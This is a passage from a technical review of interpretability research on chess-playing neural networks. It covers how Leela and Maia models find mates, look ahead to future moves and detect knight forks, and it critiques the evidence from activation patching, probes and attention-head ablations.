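Lin and colleagues' main case study is a position where White can mate in one move. White has a queen on h3, a bishop on d3 and pawns on f6 and g2. Black has a rook on f7, a knight on g7 and a pawn on h7. The queen can mate by taking the pawn on h7 (Qxh7+), because the bishop protects the queen there and the knight blocks the rook from reaching h7. But BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8 percent. It gives 35.8 percent to taking the knight with the pawn (fxg7+) and 26.1 percent to capturing on d7 with the queen.

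This failure is unusual. Lin and colleagues also tested BT4 without search on 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles, and it solved 99.6 percent of them. The case is useful for studying why BT4 goes wrong, but it may be of little help in explaining how the network normally finds mates.

Lin and colleagues look for the features behind a move by subtracting each active feature's contribution from the residual stream, one at a time, and recording how the move's probability changes. They keep the 200 features with the largest effects, then subtract each of these to see which later features change by more than 10 percent. They call the resulting graph a reasoning pathway.

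**The bishop's control of h7.** The pathway for Qxh7+ includes three Lorsa features on h7, in layers 1, 7 and 8, whose z patterns point to the bishop on d3. When Lin and colleagues blocked attention from h7 to d3 in all three, the features' activity fell sharply, but the probability of Qxh7+ fell only from 28.8 to 23.4 percent. Subtracting twice the features' contributions reduced it to 0.7 percent.

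The three features add nearly the same direction to the residual stream, with cosine similarities between 0.82 and 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random pairs. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 spreads information about the bishop's control across layers, so blocking part of it has little effect. That would explain the small first drop, but the drop to 0.7 percent is harder to interpret, because subtracting a contribution twice leaves an equally large contribution in the opposite direction. If the effect had only doubled, the probability would still have been about 18 percent.

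A Lorsa feature in the first layer marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank. It is active on g7, where the rook protects a knight, and inactive on h7, where the knight blocks the rook from defending a pawn. Lin and colleagues copied the feature's activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended both squares. The probability of Qxh7+ fell from 28.8 to 9.3 percent. Four later features on h7 dropped to zero, including one for a knight that blocks a rook's protection and one for queen checks next to the king. The activity of the layer 13 feature for mating squares fell by 31.5 percent.

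This is the strongest of the three results because the direction of the change follows from the rules of chess. If the rook defended h7, Black could take the queen. The intervention also uses an activation of a size that occurs in this position. But h7 is the target square of the move, so any disturbance there in the first layer might lower the probability of Qxh7+, regardless of what the feature represents. Lin and colleagues don't report adding a random feature of equal size to h7, or copying the rook feature to a square unrelated to the move. They did steer randomly chosen features elsewhere to check that a move's probability changes roughly in proportion to the steering strength, but that doesn't show whether the features in the case study have more specific effects than random ones.

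Taking the pawn on g2 off the board raises the probability of Qxh7+ to 91.7 percent, even though the pawn seems to have nothing to do with the mate. Subtracting the "own pawn" feature on g2 while leaving the pawn on the board has almost the same effect.

| Move | Original position | Pawn removed from the board | Pawn feature subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7+ | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| fxg7+ | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
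| Qxd7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

The close match is good evidence that the dictionary contains the direction BT4 uses to represent an own pawn, because a random direction would be very unlikely to reproduce the effect of removing the piece. The own-pawn feature is also the easiest kind to find, since it comes from the first layer and largely repeats the input.

The reason the pawn matters so much is less clear. Lin and colleagues argue that BT4 overestimates the safety the pawn provides and so chooses a cautious move over the mate. The pawn protects the queen on h3, and subtracting the pawn feature lowers the activity of a queen-exchange feature there by 37 percent. That feature tends to be more active when the queen is protected (correlation 0.52). According to this argument, the queen has more reason to move when it has less protection.

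Their follow-up tests support only a small part of this explanation. Subtracting twice the queen-exchange feature's contribution raised the probability of Qxh7+ by 3.6 percentage points, while subtracting the pawn feature raised it by 61.8. Subtracting the queen-exchange contribution also raised Qxd7 by 2 points, although Qxd7 almost disappears when the pawn is gone. A second explanation involves a feature for rook or queen checks, which moves from g2 to g7 when the pawn feature is removed. Copying its activation to g7 lowered fxg7+ from 35.8 to 32.6 percent, less than a tenth of the drop in the table. The experiments show that the g2 pawn makes the model give Qxh7+ a lower probability, but how it does so remains mostly unexplained.

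### Different features behind rival moves

In the case study, the three candidate moves depended on mostly different features. To see whether this was typical, Lin and colleagues took the two most likely moves in each of many positions and listed the 100 most influential features for each move. They divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. The last column below converts this ratio into an approximate number of shared features.

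| Positions | Overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| all | 7.05% | 13 |
| first move leads by at least 80 points | 1.63% | 3 |
| first move leads by at most 20 points | 8.39% | 15 |
| both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| randomly chosen features | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

Subtracting a feature also affects later features behind the same move far more than those behind the rival move. In positions with a clear favourite, the average change was 67.1 percent for features behind the same move and 1.8 percent for those behind the rival. Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning about the candidate moves.

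Some of this separation follows from the design of the policy head. Two moves with different source and target squares share no final vectors, so a late feature on one of those squares can contribute directly to only one of the moves. Two moves by the same piece share one of their two final vectors, and their overlap is about twice as high. Measuring the overlap at each layer would help show how much of the separation the policy head explains. It would explain less if rival moves already depended on different features in the first few layers, where information about any square can still reach any other.

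Lin and colleagues did measure by layer how a move's features gather on its two squares. For 1,000 positions, they added up the sizes of the feature effects on each square and computed

R = (W_source + W_target) / Σₚ Wₚ

where Wₚ is the total for square p. If the effects were spread evenly over the board, R would be 2/64, or about 3 percent. In BT4 it rises through the layers and comes close to 1 in the last one.

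The final value is mainly a check on the method, because by then the move's logit can depend on hardly anything else. The gradual rise is more informative because it means that squares away from the move still matter in the middle layers, where an experimenter who looked only at h3 and h7 would miss part of the computation. Feature labels should also take this shift into account. One last-layer feature marks the target square of BT4's preferred move with 99.2 percent precision and 78.7 percent recall, better than any of the tactical features. A late feature that seems to mark a fork or a mating square may therefore just mark where the network is about to move.

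### Pins and vulnerable kings in Maia-3

Monroe and colleagues trained a similar dictionary, a *cross-layer transcoder*, on an earlier checkpoint of Maia-3. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and of later ones. Theirs covers only the fourth and fifth of the network's eight layers, so features from the fourth help reconstruct the outputs of both. A feature is active when its score exceeds a learned threshold, so there is no fixed K.

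Monroe and colleagues report a reconstruction error of 1.6 percent and a sparsity of 0.90. If that sparsity means that 90 percent of the 8,192 features are inactive on a typical square, about 800 are active, compared with 30 in each of BT4's dictionaries. The lower error would then come partly from using many more features at once, and each feature would account for less of what the layer computes.

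Many features reportedly correspond to tactical motifs such as forks and pins and are most active on the squares involved. One marks an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, and another marks an enemy bishop or knight at the edge of the board that is pinned to a rook. Some features made little sense from the positions that activated them most but became clear once the active square was known.

Monroe and colleagues chose their examples more fairly than Lin and colleagues did. They took the first 20 features from each layer, since the order is arbitrary, and captioned 38 of these 40. They label six "not interpretable" and one more only partly interpretable, which leaves 31 of the 38 (82 percent) with a description. Two of the 31 are combinations, such as "either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option". The descriptions include two pins and one feature that marks squares where a knight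 can give check, but no forks, so the evidence for fork features must come from outside this sample.

The 82 percent share may be less impressive than it sounds, because Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found a pattern in the same share of random directions in a language model. Monroe and colleagues also chose these two layers partly because early tests suggested they were the easiest to interpret.

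Two of the features relate to king safety. One marks the player's own vulnerable king in a corner, and the other marks an enemy king in danger of mate on the back rank. The second is more useful because the enemy king isn't about to move, which rules out the king's own next move as the explanation, as it was for the hobby transformer's king tokens. The feature could still reflect the attacker's next move if that move is usually mate. Positions where mate is still two moves away would help show whether the feature tracks the danger or the move.

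Monroe and colleagues give no precision or recall for any of these features, so their labels are based only on the top positions. They also didn't steer the features to see whether Maia-3's moves change. Jiao and colleagues did this in Maia-2, using random features for comparison.

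## Whether squares store future moves

In the mate-in-one example, much of the information that determined BT4's move was stored on the mating square. In a mate in two, the mating piece often can't reach the mating square yet. Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela's T82 network, while choosing the first move, already stores information about the mating move on that move's target square.

In their main example, White has a queen on b3, a rook on d4 and a knight on f4, and Black's king is on h8 behind a pawn on h7. White wins by moving the knight to g6 with check. The queen covers g8, so Black has to take the knight with the h-pawn. This opens the h-file, and the rook moves to h4 for checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the first and second moves land on g6 and the third on h4. The rook can't go to h4 at the start because the knight on f4 blocks it.

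### Patching one square

Activation patching requires a second board, called the corrupted position. For this puzzle, it differs from the original on h6. Anything on that square blocks the h-file, so the rook would no longer give check from h4 and White would lose the knight for nothing.

The experimenter first runs the network on both boards and saves every square's vector after every layer. The network then processes the original board again, but after layer 10, say, the experimenter replaces the 768 numbers for h4 with those from the corrupted board. The remaining layers run as usual. If p is the normal probability of knight to g6 and p′ is its probability after the replacement, the effect is

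Δ = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(p′ / (1 − p′))

which is the drop in the move's log odds. A drop of 1.88 takes a probability of 50 percent down to 13 percent.

Repeating this for all 64 squares and 15 layers gives a map of where the difference between the boards matters. In the example, the largest effect is on h6 in the early layers, on h4 in the middle layers and on g6 in the late layers. The effects on h6 and g6 are unsurprising, because the boards differ only on h6 at the input and the policy head scores the knight move from the final vectors of f4 and g6.

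The effect on h4 is more informative. That square is empty on both boards, so its input is the same and swapping its vector before the first layer would change nothing. By the middle layers, attention must have brought information to h4 that depends on h6 and affects whether the network plays knight to g6.

### Choosing the puzzles and the corrupted boards

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed the easy ones using a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10 percent and Leela gave each at least 50 percent. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 percent, because the third move is hard to predict when the reply is uncertain. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5 percent) passed.

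For each puzzle, the researchers made a few hundred corrupted boards by adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. To qualify, a board had to lower Leela's probability for the correct move below 10 percent but barely change the weak network's log odds for it. Of the boards that passed all the filters, they used the one that changed the weak network's output least. This selection rules out obvious changes, such as a new pawn that attacks the knight's landing square. It also guarantees that the difference between the boards matters to Leela, so only the location of the effect is a finding.

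Patching the third move's target square after layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88 across the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect of patching any square other than the two target squares and the corrupted one. That maximum averaged only 0.55, even though it was taken over 61 squares. The pattern was similar when they measured the network's estimate of its winning chances instead of its move probabilities.

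In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed, as in the example. The share was 47 percent before filtering. The effects are generally much weaker in the other puzzles, so the average results mainly describe sacrifices.

### Attention between the two target squares

Information stored at h4 can affect the score of the knight move only if it reaches f4 or g6. When Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than the other 359. In 29.8 percent of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. In the example, that is from h4 to g6.

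They then set this single weight to zero. In just over 10 percent of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move dropped by more than 1.5, enough to take a probability of 50 percent down to 18 percent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. This is strong evidence for a specific link between the two squares in some puzzles. But in most puzzles the drop was smaller than 1.5, so either the information also travels by other routes or the first move often doesn't depend on it. In puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, zeroing the other weights lowered the correct move's log odds more than zeroing the link did, so the head may do something else there.

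Other heads follow the moves of one type of piece. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads by inspecting attention maps. If the network computes what a rook could do from h4, the rook heads should carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack. To test this, they blocked the information leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the piece making that move. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact so that the network could still take the move itself into account. They used only puzzles whose solution continues after the third move, so that there were later moves to compute.

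Blocking these connections lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other piece types, or the same heads at a random square, had little effect. This is the most informative of the interventions because its effect depends on piece type. If h4 held only a general signal that the sacrifice fails, we would not expect that signal to travel mainly through rook heads.

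### Reading the third move with a probe

The probe that Jenner and colleagues trained has the same structure as an attention score. Given the first move's target square t₁, the probability that the third move lands on square y is

Pr(y | t₁) = softmax over y of (U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c

where h_y is the vector of square y, and U and V are learned tables that shorten each vector to 32 numbers. The probe therefore looks for a match between two squares, such as g6 and h4, and a second probe of the same form finds the square the piece comes from. On puzzles held back from training, the accuracy for the target square peaked at 92 percent after layer 12. Probes trained on a network with random weights reached 15 percent.

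The control rules out the possibility that the probe solves the puzzles by itself from a scrambled copy of the board, but it doesn't show how much of the 92 percent requires information about the future. In some puzzles the third move may already be legal at the start, and the network might mark its square because it is a plausible first move. That can't be the reason in the example, where the knight blocks the rook. Scoring the probe separately on puzzles where the third move is illegal at the start would show how much this matters.

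The 92 percent also depends on how the puzzles were chosen. Leela solves all of them, and the opponent's reply is nearly forced. In a position with three reasonable replies, there may be no single third move to read.

### Later moves and a second line of play

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) used the same version of T82 and extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. These counts include the opponent's turns, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. The example is a 112 puzzle because its first two moves land on one square and the third lands on another. In a 123 puzzle, all three squares differ.

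Patching L12H12 has its largest effect in 112 puzzles, where it lowers the log odds by 0.73, and a much smaller effect in the other sets. In 122 and 123 puzzles, no single head stands out. L12H12 also matters more when the line ends in mate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, is more active in longer lines without mate.

For five-move puzzles, the effect of patching the fifth move's square depends on the moves just before it.

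| Set | Third, fourth and fifth moves | Effect of the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | opponent answers on the same square, player continues elsewhere | strong |
| 11234 | three different squares | moderate |
| 11233 | player lands where the opponent has just moved | barely visible |

Cruz found the same ordering for third and seventh moves, which suggests that the network reuses a mechanism at different distances. The evidence for the seventh move is weak. Probes identify its square with low accuracy, though better than on a random network, and Cruz considers the seventh move near the network's limit. Probes can also identify the opponent's moves, but patching the squares of those moves has no clear effect when they differ from the squares of the player's moves. Jenner and colleagues had noticed this for the second move and could not fully explain it.

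Cruz also selected 609 puzzles in which the network gave two good first moves, A and B, a probability of around one half each. Each move began a line with its own third move. Patching the square of B's third move often raised the probability of playing A, and vice versa. L12H12 seemed to carry information along each line separately. This is the main advance on the results of Jenner and colleagues, who studied only one line per puzzle.

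The data support Cruz's conclusion that the network considers several sequences of moves, but whether it compares them before the output is less clear. Suppose A and B are the only legal moves and each has a logit of 2. If patching lowers B's logit to 1, A's probability rises from 50 to 73 percent, although A's logit has not changed. The final softmax can produce this result even if the two lines never interact inside the network. Lin and colleagues' finding that rival moves in BT4 depend on mostly different features fits this simpler account.

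### Pattern recognition or search

Patching shows that the squares of future moves matter in many of the selected puzzles. The probe and the piece-specific heads support a stronger claim, that the network represents the future moves themselves, although this evidence is less direct. The strongest claim is that the network searches, meaning that it works through different continuations, evaluates where they lead and picks a move accordingly. Jenner and colleagues claim only "look-ahead" along one line. In a post about the paper, Jenner suspected that Leela sometimes compares lines but said that the paper doesn't show it.

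p.b., who wrote *The king token*, doubts even the weaker description. The argument began in the comments on Jenner's post with the same puzzle. A network could learn that knight to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It could then learn the exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check. p.b. calls this recognising a multi-move pattern.

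Such a network also needs information about whether h4 is available, so damaging the h4 vector would reduce its performance just as much. p.b. concludes from this that the methods can't separate pattern recognition from look-ahead, even in principle. The point is correct for the basic patching result but less convincing for the piece-specific heads, since they seem to do the same job in many different combinations, and Jenner cited the attention heads as the main evidence for mechanisms shared across a broad range of positions.

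p.b.'s next premise is that the real difference lies in generalisation. If no training game contained a bishop blocking this particular mate, a pattern recogniser would miss the defence, while an algorithm that plays out the moves would find it. Jenner replied that there are many steps between these extremes. A network might learn the block for a rook on h4 only, for any rook on the h-file, for any rook mate or for bishop mates too. p.b. regards all of these as pattern recognition, however broad, and reserves "look-ahead" for the ability to examine a position never seen before and find what is there. Part of the dispute is therefore about the word.

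In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), p.b. built a test from this argument. Leela also estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. p.b. reasoned that if the network plays the first move of a mating combination because it has found the mate, it should also predict a win. Composed chess problems should suit this test because they look unlike ordinary games and their solutions are hard to guess. p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of a German composers' association, checked them with Stockfish and kept the 1,895 where White has exactly one winning move.

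Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the mating problems. Its estimated chance of winning averaged around 40 percent in the problems it solved and 30 percent in those it missed. Longer mates didn't lower the estimate, and Leela solved them more often than short ones, even though longer mates should be harder to calculate. When White was far behind in material, the estimate dropped to about zero even in solved problems. p.b. concludes that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's skill, but accepts that it may occasionally contribute.

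Jenner replied that these problems are probably too hard. Leela may get the first move right because the move looks natural, without detecting why it wins, and the weak-network filter was meant to exclude such cases. p.b. had considered a similar filter but expected people to object that it would select puzzles transformers are bad at. Jenner found it plausible that look-ahead explains only a small part of Leela's strength, but disagreed that the test rules out a larger part.

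The result for depth is the weakest part of the test. p.b. suggests that short mates have more surprising first moves because the composer has fewer later moves to make clever. If so, the comparison can't separate the effect of depth from the effect of a surprising first move.

The estimated winning chances are stronger evidence, but their meaning depends on Leela's training. The value head, which produces them, learned from the results of self-play games. If a network gives the only winning move a probability of 40 percent and every other move loses, a win estimate near 40 percent is consistent with its own play. But a network that had reliably calculated the mate should give that move a much higher probability, so the low estimates do count against reliable calculation in these problems.

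### The same puzzle through the logit lens

Patching shows which squares matter but not which move the network ranks highest at intermediate layers. The logit lens shows this by feeding the vectors from an intermediate layer to the policy head as if they came from the last one. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) applies it to knight forks. In T82, every layer also rescales the residual stream, so *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek) sets the output of all later attention and feed-forward steps to zero but keeps the rescaling.

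They applied the lens to the puzzle with the knight sacrifice. Layers are numbered from 0 to 14.

| After layer | Knight to g6 | Rook to c4 | Queen to g8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 69.4% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 1.9% |
| 9 | 14.7% | 13.3% | 5.9% |
| 11 | 35.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 12 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 13 | 33.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 14 | 70.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

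For several layers, the model's most likely move is a rook move that attacks Black's queen. The sacrifice becomes the most likely move only at layer 9, and its probability passes 50 percent at layer 12, where attention head L12H12 can bring information from h4 to g6. This agrees with the patching results, in which the third move's square matters most just before layer 12.

The early rows need caution because the policy head was trained on the last layer's vectors. A low probability at layer 4 may mean only that the policy head can't decode the information in its current form. The lens gives the sacrifice 9.8 percent even before the first layer, when no square has received information from any other, so that number can't reflect any calculation about the rook.

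### Solutions that later layers drop

The 2025 version of *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reported that when the policies from different layers played one another, strength rose almost steadily with depth, with the largest gains after layer 11. But some layers solved puzzles that later layers got wrong, and the ranking of moves changed considerably until late in the network. That version included no interventions to explain why.

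The 2026 version is retitled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. Its main claim is now that the network often computes the right tactical solution, but a learned preference for safe moves then overrides it. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the correct first move leads at some intermediate layer but not at the end. Using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. In 3,781 of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still led after layer 13 and lost its lead in the final layer.

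Forgetting is less common in ordinary puzzles. The full network solves 88.6 percent of a general set of 10,000. Based on the recovery rates that Sandmann and colleagues report for their steering experiment, roughly 450 of these puzzles were forgotten, or about two fifths of the failures. A few of these may be coincidences, since a move can rank first at one of many layers for reasons unrelated to the solution.

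In one forgotten puzzle, Black can sacrifice the queen on b1 and mate with a rook on the next turn. The queen sacrifice is the most probable move from layer 8 to layer 13, where its probability is 57.0 percent. In the final layer it falls to 36.0 percent, just behind a pawn move at 36.1 percent. The value head gives Black only an 8.3 percent chance of winning in this position, but 99.3 percent once the queen has captured on b1. The network therefore gives the sacrifice a sizeable probability without predicting a win, which is the mismatch p.b. was looking for.

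To test whether look-ahead fails in forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on them. In 85.9 percent of the puzzles they could test, patching the third move's square had more effect than 95 percent of patches on random squares. Probes identified the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles. They then cut the L12H12 link in 2,068 puzzles where this kind of look-ahead was present and the correct move led after layer 13. The correct move lost its lead in 29.9 percent of these puzzles, compared with 9.8 percent when they cut the head's other 4,095 links instead.

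These good controls show that the link often contributes to a solution the network ends up rejecting, but not that it produced the solution in most cases. Cutting a similar link in layer 13 as well raised the figure to 44.4 percent, so the correct move still came out ahead in more than half of the puzzles. The researchers point out that other routes may carry the same information. The network may also favour the move for simpler reasons.

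### A preference for safety

Sandmann and colleagues' explanation for the override brings in king safety, measured by Stockfish 8's formula. For each layer they computed

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before)]

where π(m) is the probability that the lens gives to move m and c is a Stockfish score. If a layer puts 75 percent on a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 25 percent on one that worsens it by 40, Δc is 5. In 10,000 positions from engine games, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king or reduce the opponent's threats. Their preference for moves that create threats or expose the enemy king declined.

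This measures the effect of the chosen moves, not king safety as encoded in any square's vector. To look for a cause, the researchers found the direction in the activations that most increases each preference and steered the network against it. Reducing the emphasis on the opponent's threats after layer 13 helped most. On puzzles not used to choose the setting, it raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, well above the result for random directions. With one fixed setting, the network solved 519 puzzles it had failed without steering, but failed 129 it had solved. Steering against the preference for its own king's safety helped less than steering against the other three preferences.

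The same setting recovered 62.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles in the general set, but it also solved 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved, so it does more than restore an overridden answer. Tactical puzzles often reward sacrifices and attacks, so making the network favor such moves more would help with both groups. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles supports the override explanation, but if a correct move already scores close to the top move, any change in its favor should also be more likely to put it first.

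Bad training targets are unlikely to have caused the forgetting. Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search used in Leela's training on the forgotten puzzles, and it put an average of 93.1 percent of its visits on the correct move. If these positions had occurred in training, the targets would have put most of their weight on that move.

In 97.0 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the value head favors the position after the correct move when given that position as a new input. Trying each legal move and comparing the resulting evaluations would therefore solve most of these puzzles. A single pass through the network evidently doesn't perform an equivalent search reliably, even one move deep.

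The value head separates solved from forgotten puzzles more clearly than p.b.'s compositions would suggest. Its average win estimate before the first move is 63.0 percent for solved puzzles and 21.6 percent for forgotten ones. That fits Jenner's suspicion that the compositions were too hard to be representative. But the estimates are close to the average value of the positions after each move, weighted by the network's move probabilities. A high estimate may therefore reflect a strong preference for the right move, regardless of how the network arrived at that preference.

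### What is on h4, and in which positions

Patching shows that the h4 vector contains information that differs between the two boards and affects the first move. It can't reveal information that is the same on both boards, and it can't show what the difference means. The vector could record that a rook would mate from h4, that the h-file is open above h4, or only that this familiar sacrifice works.

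Different corrupted boards could help separate these readings. A pawn on h6 blocks the file. p.b.'s black knight on g2 leaves the file open but can capture the rook on h4. A black bishop on d2 leaves the file open and doesn't attack h4, but can block the check by moving to h6. If h4 records whether the rook mates there, its vector should change in a similar way on all three boards, and swapping in the vector from any of them should make the sacrifice less likely. If it records only an open file, only the pawn should have a large effect. Testing many rare defences would also address p.b.'s question about generalisation, especially if the experimenter could remove one type of defence from the training games.

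The puzzle filter limits how far these results extend. It removes easy tactics, quiet positions, lines with several plausible replies and puzzles that Leela gets wrong. Sandmann and colleagues restored some of the puzzles Leela gets wrong, but still required forced replies and a solution that the weak network misses. Jenner observed informally that the mechanisms are much rarer in random positions, and noted that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in normal ones. For example, a knight that needs four moves to reach an outpost usually has several routes, and the opponent has many replies. None of these experiments tests whether the network represents that outpost as a square the knight will move to.

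## Removing attention heads: the supposed knight-fork detector

Jenner and colleagues tested look-ahead in T82 by replacing activations and cutting individual attention links. A coarser method is to remove a whole attention head by subtracting its output from the residual stream, then measure how a move's logit changes.

In the summer of 2026, David Litman used this method to study how the smallest version of Maia-3, with 5 million parameters, handles knight forks. One head mattered much more than the others, but Litman's later tests showed that it also affects knight moves that fork nothing, so it is not the fork detector it first appeared to be.

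### Where the fork's logit jumps

The small model has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with eight heads in each. Litman collected 500 safe knight forks of king and queen from Lichess games. In one, Black's knight moves from e4 to f2, where it attacks the white king on h1 and the white queen on d3.

In *Fork around and find out part 2*, Litman used the logit lens to follow the fork's logit through 18 points in the network, from the input to the final output. The Elo input was 2700, so the model was predicting the moves of very strong players. Litman reports that in 92 percent of the positions, the logit first passed 2.5 right after layer 5's attention step. An attention step is a plausible place for the jump, since a fork depends on several squares.

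The second-best move first passed the threshold at layer 5 in only about 18 percent of positions, which suggests that layer 5 is not just where the model selects good moves of any kind. Litman also edited the boards to find out which part of the fork mattered. Deleting the queen leaves a knight move that only gives check, and moving the king to a safe square leaves one that only attacks the queen.

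| Knight move | Positions where the logit first passes 2.5 at layer 5's attention step |
|---|---|
| check and attack on the queen | 92% |
| check only | 70% |
| attack on the queen only | 32% |
| neither | 6% |

A check alone preserves most of the jump. After Litman deleted the queen, the model still ranked the knight move first in only 172 of the 500 positions (34 percent), about half the number that showed the jump. So the jump doesn't just mark the model's top-ranked move. But some of the remaining checks are still very strong. In the example, knight to f2 is checkmate with or without the queen on d3.

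The fixed threshold makes these shares hard to compare, because a weaker move may pass 2.5 only in a late layer, or never. The logits themselves are more informative. Litman combined them as

I = fork − check only − queen attack only + neither

If the four logits were 7, 5, 3 and 1, the check would add 4, the queen attack would add 2, and I would be 0. A positive I would mean that the fork adds more than the sum of the two. Litman expected a positive I, because a rare move that wins a queen seems important enough for the network to represent separately. Instead, it stayed near zero through most of the network and reached about 1.5 only at the end. That late rise is not negligible, since 1.5 logits multiply a move's odds by about 4.5. But at layer 5, where the jump occurs, the fork's score looks like the sum of a check and a queen attack. This was already some evidence against a dedicated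 fork detector in that layer, although the logit lens would miss a fork feature that did not yet affect the move scores.

### A head with a knight-shaped pattern

A head in Maia-3 adds two scores to determine how much square i takes from square j:

eᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + bᵢⱼ

The first term is the usual dot product. The second is the *geometric attention bias*, Maia-3's counterpart to *smolgen* in T82. Monroe and colleagues use it because ordinary distance is a poor guide to how squares relate in chess. A rook on an open file can move from e1 to e8 in one move, while a king needs seven.

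The model stores a set of templates, each with one number for every pair of squares, or 4,096 in total. All layers and heads share them. For each position, a small network compresses the board into a short summary and uses it to compute how much of each template every head should receive. The bias for a head is then

b = Σₜ cₜ Tₜ

where Tₜ is a template and cₜ is the amount of it. The 5-million-parameter model has 64 templates. A head can therefore follow rook moves in one position and king moves in another, and Monroe and colleagues show a head in a Leela network that shifts towards king moves late in the game.

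They also compared the two scores in the largest Maia-3, using 30,000 positions. The bias pattern for a given square was similar from one position to the next (average correlation 0.77), but the patterns for different squares in the same position were unrelated (0.005). For the dot product, the average correlation was 0.23 between positions and 0.82 between squares. The bias thus mostly reflects how squares relate geometrically, while the dot product tends to highlight the same pieces from every square.

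In head 5 of layer 5, the bias forms almost exactly the pattern of a knight's moves. In Litman's example, the scores for attention from f2 to the two forked pieces are:

| Square | Geometric bias | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| d3 (queen) | 3.05 | 0.62 |
| h1 (king) | 3.39 | 1.45 |

Compared with a score of 0, the bias multiplies the two squares' weights in the softmax by 21 and 30, while the dot product multiplies them by only 1.9 and 4.3. The same head also links the knight to its landing square, with e4 giving f2 23.8 percent of its attention, about 15 times an equal share. These links look suited to detecting a fork, because they can bring information about both targets to the landing square.

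### Removing head 5

Litman removed each head of layer 5 in turn in 100 fork positions. Without head 5, the fork's logit fell by an average of 2.94, and the fork was no longer the top move in 62 positions. Removing any other head in the layer changed the logit by at most 0.14 and displaced the fork as the top move in at most 11 positions. *One attention head carries knight forks*, Litman's post introducing the analysis software, gives the drop for head 5 as 2.78, a difference within what one would expect from two samples of this size. In a sweep of all 64 heads over 300 forks, this head also ranked far ahead of the rest.

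If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 2.78 in a move's logit divides its odds by 16. For example, a fork's probability would fall from 80 percent to 20 percent.

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) examined a common mistake in removing attention heads, using GPT-2 small, an early language model. The code set a slice of the attention layer's final output to zero as if it belonged to one head, but the layer had already mixed the heads together by then. The effects measured this way had almost no correlation with those of correct removals (0.057), and the two methods disagreed on all five of the most important heads. Litman noticed the problem and used the layer's weights to compute exactly what head 5 contributes.

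Even a correct removal can understate what a component does. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied language models in which some later components counteract an important earlier one. When the earlier component is removed, the later ones stop counteracting it, so the output changes less than it otherwise would. If Maia-3's last two layers behave like this, the figures of 2.78 and 0.14 could both be too low. Two heads that carry the same information could also each look dispensable when Litman removes only one. The result is therefore strong evidence that the fork's score depends on head 5, but weaker evidence that the other heads contribute little.

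### Four labels that fit the same result

Every position in these experiments contained a good knight move, so the jump and the removal could not show whether the head's role was specific to forks or applied to good knight moves in general. Litman pointed this out before running the decisive tests. The table lists four possible labels for head 5 and how removing the head should change a move's logit if each label is correct. The last column gives the average changes Litman later measured.

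| Move | Any fork | Knight forks only | Any knight move | Worth of a knight move | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| knight fork | falls | falls | falls | falls | −2.78 |
| pawn fork | falls | no change | no change | no change | +0.10 |
| good knight attack | no change | no change | falls | falls | −0.67 |
| pointless knight move | no change | no change | falls | rises | +0.78 |

The first row fits all four labels, so a larger sample of knight forks would make the 2.78 more precise but would not help to choose between the labels.

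The pawn forks are a useful control because they use the same tactic with a different piece. Over 250 positions where a pawn forks the king and queen, removing head 5 raised the fork's logit by an average of 0.10. When Litman repeated the sweep on 300 pawn forks, no single head dominated. These results rule out a general fork detector, but not one specific to knight forks. The knight moves in the last two rows count against that narrower label.

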